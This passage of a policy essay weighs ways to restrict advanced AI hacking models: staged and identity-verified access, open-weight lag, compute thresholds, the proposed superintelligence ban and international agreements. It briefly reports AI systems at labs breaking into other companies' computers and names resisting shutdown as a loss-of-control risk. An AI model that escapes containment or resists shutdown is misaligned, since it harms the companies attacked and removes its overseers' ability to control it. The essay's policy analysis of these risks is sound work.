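On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

OpenAI restricts access to its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, by capability as well as by customer. It classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its own risk framework, and began releasing it in September. Ordinary subscribers can use Astra for most work, but the public version refuses advanced security requests. Only a small group of testers was to have its full hacking capabilities at first, and OpenAI plans to give more defenders looser safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. The restrictions mainly affect security workers outside the programme, because most other users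 never wanted to look for security flaws.

Restricting a model to a few users may not keep others from gaining access. Tom's Hardware reports that unauthorised people used information from a data breach to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April. Semafor reports that American officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company.

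The chance of a leak grows with the number of partners. Suppose each partner has an independent 1% chance a year of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 10% with 10 partners and about 63% with 100. But a leaked login does less lasting damage than leaked weights, because the provider can close the account when it notices. The April case shows that vetting can fail, though it presumably still kept most would-be attackers out.

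### Access by verified identity

Staged programmes choose mainly among organisations. Providers can reach more defenders by letting individuals prove who they are, as OpenAI began to do in February 2026 with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Such a system works in roughly three steps:

1. The user shows an identity document, and perhaps evidence of an employer or of security work.
2. The provider links that identity to an account and relaxes some filters for it.
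3. The provider watches how the account is used and can withdraw access or report a crime.

This is a licence run by a company. In the compliance condition, it raises p, the chance of conviction, because an attacker who uses a verified account has given the company his name. It should deter people with careers to lose more than it deters a foreign intelligence officer with a false passport. Like the background checks on anthrax researchers, it cannot reveal a person's intentions.

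Suppose a provider receives 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 10% of the lawful ones. It then blocks 95 malicious requests and 9,990 lawful ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are lawful.

Now suppose the provider verifies the users behind 80% of the lawful requests and lets them skip the filter, but the senders of 5 malicious requests also get verified. The filter then blocks 1,998 lawful requests and about 90 malicious ones. Compared with filtering everyone, this lets through 7,992 more lawful requests and about five more malicious ones. That is a very good tradeoff if the five involve ordinary crimes, but possibly a terrible one if they come from the most capable attackers, who are also the most likely to obtain a convincing identity.

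If Anthropic had already verified its users' nationalities and the government had accepted a partial cut-off, the company could have kept serving Americans during the June suspension. But many people use a model through another company's software, and the model's provider may know only that company. To check everyone, the provider would need its business customers to identify their own users. Legitimate users who value their privacy or lack suitable documents would then lose access.

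Verified access would only partly have solved Hugging Face's problem. A verified account might have got past the refusals if Hugging Face had arranged one before the attack, but the log and the stolen credentials in it would still have gone to an outside provider. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 customers for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, which makes the service less suitable for a victim with secrets to protect.

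### How long a restriction can hold

A developer or government can withhold a hosted model's capabilities only until someone publishes an open-weight model that is about as good. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average, based on an index that combines many tests. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates predate Mythos, and neither measures hacking separately.

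In hacking, the lag depends heavily on the task. Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws in the Amazon report, so there was no lag for those. There was some lag in June for autonomous attacks of the kind Stamos attributed only to Mythos, but nobody could yet say how long it would be. Moussouris, who was arguing for the controls to end, expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos "within months". Anthropic has an interest in its models looking hard to match, but it also warned that the whole industry would soon have more models with powerful hacking abilities.

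Selected organisations were using Mythos by April 2026. A lag of three to eight months from then would put an open-weight equivalent between July and December. The lag could be longer if Mythos was an unusually large advance, or if the developers of open-weight models tune them to do well on tests. It could be shorter if developers use distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. A restriction that keeps rival developers from collecting a model's answers might therefore lengthen the lag as well as take advantage of it, which is one argument for limiting access by nationality.

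The lag also determines what share of their head start defenders lose when access is interrupted. A two-week suspension uses up about 15% of a three-month head start, or about 6% of an eight-month one. The American institutions that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June lost that much, and partners abroad lost more. Once an open-weight equivalent appears, attackers get the capability at the same time as the defenders who were left off the list.

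## What the cases show about proposed AI bans and licences

The US government's controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. Since then, American legislators and the Chinese government have proposed rules that would last much longer, and some would apply before a company had finished training a model. Beccaria's objection is stronger against some of these rules than others, because AI chips are much harder to copy than published weights. The objection also depends on the danger coming from people who would break the law, which may not be true of AI.

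### The proposals in December 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's copy of their press release, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Their summary from three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included AI that only matched people across a broad range of tasks, so the definition has narrowed.

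The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, reportedly defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a model publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill combines a permanent ban, a temporary ban and a licence.

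The bill also bans any system that shows a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify its own functions. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that another of these traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. According to the sponsors' own press release, AI models can already automate such research. The article concludes that the bill would outlaw systems in use today. Casar says it would not pause all AI systems. That may be true, but it does not address whether the bill would ban the most advanced ones.

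People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that both company decision-makers and people acting without a company could be imprisoned for reckless violations. Severe penalties for breaking an unclear rule are likely to make people avoid lawful work too. For example, a laboratory might drop a harmless project because a prosecutor could later describe it as automating AI research.

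The bill was still in committee in early November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive it then. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He hopes some Republicans would support it.

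Democrats will control the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will still be four short of the 60 Senate votes usually needed to end debate, and far short of the two-thirds majorities required to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes President Trump as hostile to anything that could hinder the AI industry. He prefers the voluntary accord that he and six chief executives signed in September, under which companies have internal and external auditors assess safety.

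A more modest Senate draft would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. The Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar are negotiating it (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The draft would cover only the most capable models and would require developers to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). A company could release a model unless the government objected, and could challenge an objection in federal court. Encryption exporters had no such right when the State Department refused them a licence.

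These terms come mostly from unnamed aides and a lobbyist, because the senators had published no text by mid-September. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. In late November, Cruz still hoped that the parties would agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties support bills requiring the leading developers to adopt a risk-management framework. Such bills would regulate how developers work but would not deny anyone access to a model.

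China has drafted export controls on its most advanced AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists technical criteria that include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards. Under the draft, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps without a licence, whereas the US directive of June treated such remote access as an export. The public consultation on the Chinese draft was due to close on 15 November.

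The Chinese draft would also affect open-weight models, since sending the weights of a covered model abroad could require approval. Weights that are already public would reportedly be exempt, and the commerce ministry promised to clear open-source technology immediately on filing. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what that would mean in practice.

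In the United States, the Ban Act could restrict open weights without mentioning them. According to *Reason*'s interpretation, it would forbid anyone to possess a system with any of the listed traits, even on a private computer. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang propose a narrower limit in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They oppose publishing the weights of models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

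### What a computing threshold would catch

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would reach the Ban Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month. Buying and powering that many chips is a large project for a company but a small one for a major state. Ten thousand chips is about 1.5% of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025.

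The threshold would also miss some capable models. Engineers commonly estimate training operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters a model uses at a time and by the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in its training data. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

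That is a third of the threshold, so the model that many commentators took as proof that chip controls had failed would not have counted as advanced AI.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, though it could be anywhere from five to 14. If the eight-month rate holds, developers will be able to match a 10^25-operation model with 10^24 operations in about 27 months. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but the rule would then cover more universities and small companies each year.

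### Which precedents fit which targets

A government can restrict large training runs, chips, access to hosted models or the publication of weights. These differ from one another about as much as uranium differs from encryption software, but people who compare AI to guns or to uranium usually treat it as one thing.

The ratings below are rough judgements. "Cost of copying" means what someone else would pay to make another usable unit or, for a training run, to repeat the run. "Substitutes" means the alternatives available to a wrongdoer.

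| Target | Cost of copying | Visibility of production | Producers | Substitutes | Value for defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Almost nothing | Very low | Many | Many | High |
| Drugs | Low to moderate | High for crops, low for laboratories | Many | Many | Little |
| Handguns | Moderate | Moderate, low for home-made guns | Many | Other weapons | Disputed |
| Pathogens | Low for anyone with a sample | Low | Many laboratories | Natural sources, for some | High, for vaccines |
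| Nuclear material | Very high | Fairly high under inspection | Few states | Few | Mostly deterrence |
| Large training runs | High but falling | Fairly high | Few companies | Smaller or later models | High |
| Chips | Very high | High at the factory, low after sale | Very few | Rented or weaker chips | Indirect |
| Hosted access | High without the weights | High to the provider | Several companies | Other hosted or open-weight models | High |
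| Published weights | Almost nothing | Low after publication | Several companies | Other published models | High |

Published weights are most like encryption software, because a ban after publication would mostly bind the people willing to delete their copies. But one programmer could write PGP, while training a leading model takes thousands of chips. A rule about publication could therefore be enforced against a few large companies, provided it applied before they published. A rule in one country would not stop a company in another from publishing a similar model.

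Running a very large model also takes many GPUs. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model requires at least 25 of them. Few hobbyists own that many, but a criminal group with some money could rent them.

Chips are easier to control than software because hardly anyone can make them. They are more like the advanced milling machines that CoCom tried to keep from the Soviet Union than the nuclear material to which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare them. Chips have a huge lawful market, pass through many resellers and give off no radiation for an inspector to detect. The methamphetamine shortage of 1995 is also a useful precedent, because supply was concentrated there too and the shortage still faded.

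Large training runs have more in common with uranium enrichment. Both need big buildings, a lot of electricity and scarce equipment, and few organisations carry them out. But an inspector who finds a data centre must still work out whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, since the same chips can do both. Better algorithms also keep reducing the size of the training run needed for a given result, roughly tenfold every two or three years, and enrichment has not become easier at a comparable rate.

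Access to a hosted AI model has no close precedent among physical goods. Regulators who license anthrax laboratories also check who the users are, but those laboratories keep samples on site, while customers use a hosted model without having a copy of it.

The new version of OxyContin is a better guide to how people respond to a filter. People who had misused the old pill switched to heroin, and someone refused by a hosted model can similarly try an open-weight one. If the open-weight model works as well, the filter prevents little harm, and users who switch may be more dangerous than before because their provider can no longer monitor them.

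The slogan usually comes from arguments about handguns, which are a poor guide to most AI rules. The Chicago research is useful mainly for showing that offenders vary in how easily they can get guns. An AI restriction may likewise stop isolated amateurs while barely slowing organised groups with money and contacts. How useful such a restriction would be depends on whether amateurs could do catastrophic harm with AI.

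The needs of defenders complicate restrictions on all four AI targets. Companies including Microsoft, Cisco and Hugging Face have joined an alliance that Nvidia announced in July, which argues that security teams need models they can inspect and run themselves. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the chips for running such models, but Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack is an example of the need. China's draft could make these models harder to get outside China. It might also delay foreign criminals, though they could presumably download the same weights soon after the first legal release.

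### Misuse by outsiders and accidents at developers

Beccaria's argument rests on the assumption that lawful users are harmless. If they are, a ban does good only by stopping malicious users, and the lawful users who obey it lose access without making anyone safer. The assumption is mostly right if the danger is that people outside the AI companies will use AI to make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Constraining the companies is then a side effect of trying to stop those outsiders.

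Another danger is that a developer will lose control of its own system. The developer would then cause the harm, even though it might be trying to obey the law. The rule is meant to constrain such developers, among others, so the fact that it binds those who obey it is not an objection to it.

If five developers each have a 2% chance a year of accidentally causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 9.6% a year. If four obey a ban and the fifth ignores it, the chance falls to 2%. But if only the fifth was dangerous to begin with, the same compliance would not reduce the risk.

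The result also depends on who ignores the ban. If the fifth developer is reckless and has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, the ban reduces the total chance of a disaster only from about 35% to 30%. The ban could even raise the risk if the other developers' staff and customers moved to the fifth and made its work more dangerous. The remaining question is whether rival companies and states would comply and, if not, how much risk they would add.

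The sponsors of the Ban Act mainly worry about loss of control over AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites cases in which systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' computers. These incidents show that developers can fail to contain the models they test, but because the damage was limited, they are much weaker evidence that a future system could destroy humanity. Sanders acknowledges that such fears may prove misplaced but thinks the warnings are serious enough to act on.

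The list of precursor traits in his bill mixes the two dangers. Helping someone design a biological weapon is mainly a misuse risk, while resisting shutdown is a risk of losing control. Beccaria's objection is relevant to the weapons rule but is a weak argument against the shutdown rule.

The Senate draft has a gap by the same test. A power to block releases could keep a dangerous model from outsiders, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. The draft's duty to design models safely might have helped if it covered tests inside the company. Auditors would also have to examine models at that stage, which may be getting harder. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, told AP that it is becoming more difficult to understand why the models do what they do.

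The same rule can reduce one danger and increase the other. A pause on the largest training runs would reduce the chance of an accident at an American laboratory, but it could leave defenders without a better tool for repairing software while foreign attackers' models improved. Anyone judging the pause has to estimate both effects.

### Preparing for capabilities to spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should rely mainly on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm from capabilities that have already spread. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors obtain a capability. Knowledge of how to build strong models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so they expect such limits would have to become increasingly intrusive. They also warn that relying on a few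 approved developers would create single points of failure. EncroChat's customers all relied on one encrypted phone service, and when police hacked it in 2020, they could read messages from users across Europe.

They think defences work better close to the harm. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a fraudster from a charity, but an email provider can detect that the same message has gone to a million strangers with a suspicious link. Blocking the message at that point doesn't hinder honest writers and works whichever model the fraudster used.

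This argument is convincing for spam and much ordinary crime, but less so for harms that defenders cannot quickly repair. A company can sometimes fix a software flaw within days, whereas making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Even easy repairs can be slow, as when websites kept accepting export-grade encryption for 15 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that those websites are evidence for investing in maintenance, and that a restriction would not have protected them for 15 years either. The strength of their case depends on how bad the worst misuse could be. They also doubt that a catastrophic loss of control is likely enough to justify restricting development. Anyone who disagrees will find resilience insufficient, because no preparation would let society withstand its own destruction.

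Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, is also sceptical of nonproliferation as an answer to misuse. She wrote in 2025 that the first developer to reach a new capability usually spends far more than those who follow. That leaves an "adaptation buffer", a period when the capability exists but few people have it. Governments can use this time to find out what the capability does and strengthen defences, for example by having companies check orders for synthetic DNA.

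Her argument fits the record of past restrictions, most of which only delayed the spread of a technology at best, and it explains why delay has little value unless someone uses the time. But the buffer may be too short. Before Mythos, open-weight models trailed the best models by three to eight months, and a hospital system may take longer than that to replace old software. The buffer also starts only when someone outside the company knows about the capability, so a developer that keeps a dangerous result secret leaves everyone else less time.

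Restrictions and resilience can therefore support each other. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to prepare for a new kind of attack, and attackers will get the capability in eight. A staged release that delays attackers by four months would give the hospitals time to finish. The delay would achieve nothing if the hospitals never started preparing, and it would be unnecessary if they could prepare in six months.

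### Restricting a few capabilities

In *Protecting society from AI misuse*, Markus Anderljung, Julian Hazell and Moritz von Knebel make a case for narrow restrictions, a middle course between resilience and broad bans. They set three conditions for a restriction: the potential harm is high, other measures are not enough, and there is a targeted way to intervene. They trace the steps a malicious user must complete, from getting a capability to doing harm, and look for the step where a restriction would burden lawful users least. They call the balance between preventing misuse and hindering lawful use the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff".

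The break-even harm depends heavily on how well a rule targets malicious use. Suppose one in 10,000 users of a capability is malicious, each lawful use is worth one unit, and a rule stops half of all malicious use. If the rule also stops 80% of lawful use, each malicious user must do about 16,000 units of harm to justify it. If it stops only 1%, about 200 units are enough.

Some dangerous capabilities are probably easy to separate from ordinary use. Most people never need help designing a toxin, and those who do often work for an institution that can vouch for them. Hacking is much harder to separate, as Fable 5's stricter filter showed when it caught harmless requests. A rule that works for biology may therefore be a bad model for computer security.

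A filter also does little to protect open-weight models, since users can usually retrain them to remove refusals. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small models. The removal did not noticeably harm the models' general abilities, and they stayed poor at the subject even after being retrained on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, and larger models might work out some of what was missing.

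If this method works for large models, a developer could publish weights that keep most of their value for lawful uses, and a government would have less reason to ban publication. The method would not help with abilities such as hacking, which come from general programming skill.

Opponents of narrow rules worry that such rules will expand, as CoCom's list and the American list of the most dangerous pathogens both did. A rule that expires unless officials renew it would reduce this risk. It would also require officials to state regularly whether attackers can now get the capability elsewhere.

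### Keeping AI weapons from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour nonproliferation mainly to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from using AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure. They want governments to track advanced chips and developers to guard model weights against theft, and they would require safeguards on hosted models. They think threats of sabotage, rather than these measures, would restrain the great powers.

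Their plan has the advantage of giving rivals a common interest. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear states and worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty while pointing thousands of warheads at each other. China's draft export controls suggest that its government also sees some reason to limit the spread of advanced models, though it may care more about keeping a commercial advantage.

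Terrorists are also easier to stop than states. A group that needs 10,000 chips for a month is likely to attract attention, whereas a government can order its officials to ignore such use. Even with a weapon, terrorists may struggle to use it well, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

A terrorist does not need to train a model, because he can use one that somebody else has published or stolen. Chip tracking therefore protects against him only if model weights also stay secret, and a single developer in any country could undo that protection by publishing an equivalent model. The nuclear comparison is misleading here because a developer that gives away its weights still has them, unlike a state that gives away enriched uranium.

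Nonproliferation also leaves the most powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and governments. Philip Zimmermann would have seen that as a danger in itself. The Crypto AG operation shows that governments sometimes secretly exploit a privileged position, against allies as well as enemies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can answer that a world in which any small group could start a pandemic would be worse. That comparison is reasonable for weapons but does not justify restricting every advanced use of AI.

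Limiting the number of developers reduces the risk of accidents only if those that remain are careful. Two companies in a close race might take more risks than five that had agreed on common rules.

### An international ban

Supporters of an international ban think nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it.

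Some people inside the industry also support a ban. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who considers an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of current development. Such employees know the technology and may be risking their careers by speaking out, but they are not representative of their colleagues.

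If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a government that cheated on this ban would endanger itself, whereas one that cheats on a chemical weapons treaty gets a weapon it can use on others. That gives states an unusual reason to comply, but only if they believe the argument. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports, and a leader who believes that has a strong reason to cheat or to suspect that others will.

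The features associated with compliance under past treaties give mixed evidence about whether an AI ban would hold. The chip supply has a strong chokepoint, and large data centres are hard to hide. Developers could also keep using today's models for most lawful purposes under a ban on superintelligence, so they would give up less now than under a ban on all advanced AI. But a superintelligence might be worth more to an army than any weapon in history, and the record of biological weapons shows that a state can break a ban when it badly wants a weapon and nobody inspects its laboratories. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China that includes basic inspections, which would be a modest start.

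An American ban without an agreement would be a harder case because, as TechRadar notes, foreign companies could continue. Casar acknowledges that people in the industry object to a domestic pause for this reason. If Chinese developers are only months behind, they could soon catch up to where American companies had stopped. They might then progress more slowly without newer American models to learn from, but the United States would probably lose its lead if the pause lasted a few years.

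Whether that matters depends on which danger one is worried about. For someone worried about Chinese military power, it could be decisive. For someone worried about accidents, it depends on whether Chinese developers would be more likely to cause one than the Americans they overtook. To reduce the problem, the Ban Act directs the government to seek an international ban and to use export controls in the meantime. The United States has more influence over other countries' AI than most governments, because Nvidia is American. But nobody knows how much the chip controls have slowed China, and a government that used them to make other countries pause would have to be willing to pause too.

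A pause could also let whoever breaks it later make a larger jump than would have been possible at the start, if chip factories keep working and researchers keep improving algorithms. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, have drafted an agreement meant to prevent this by capping the size of training runs, moving AI chips into monitored facilities and restricting some research. The research restrictions are the most troubling part because they would mean policing ideas and publications, as the American government tried to do with Daniel Bernstein's encryption program.

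The length of a ban affects how hard it is to enforce. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban would end if scientists solved the safety problem, whereas the Ban Act's prohibition is permanent. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a capability that takes 10,000 chips a month to train today will take about 310 chips a month to train 40 months from now. Many more organisations could then afford the training run, and inspectors would have to search for much smaller sites.
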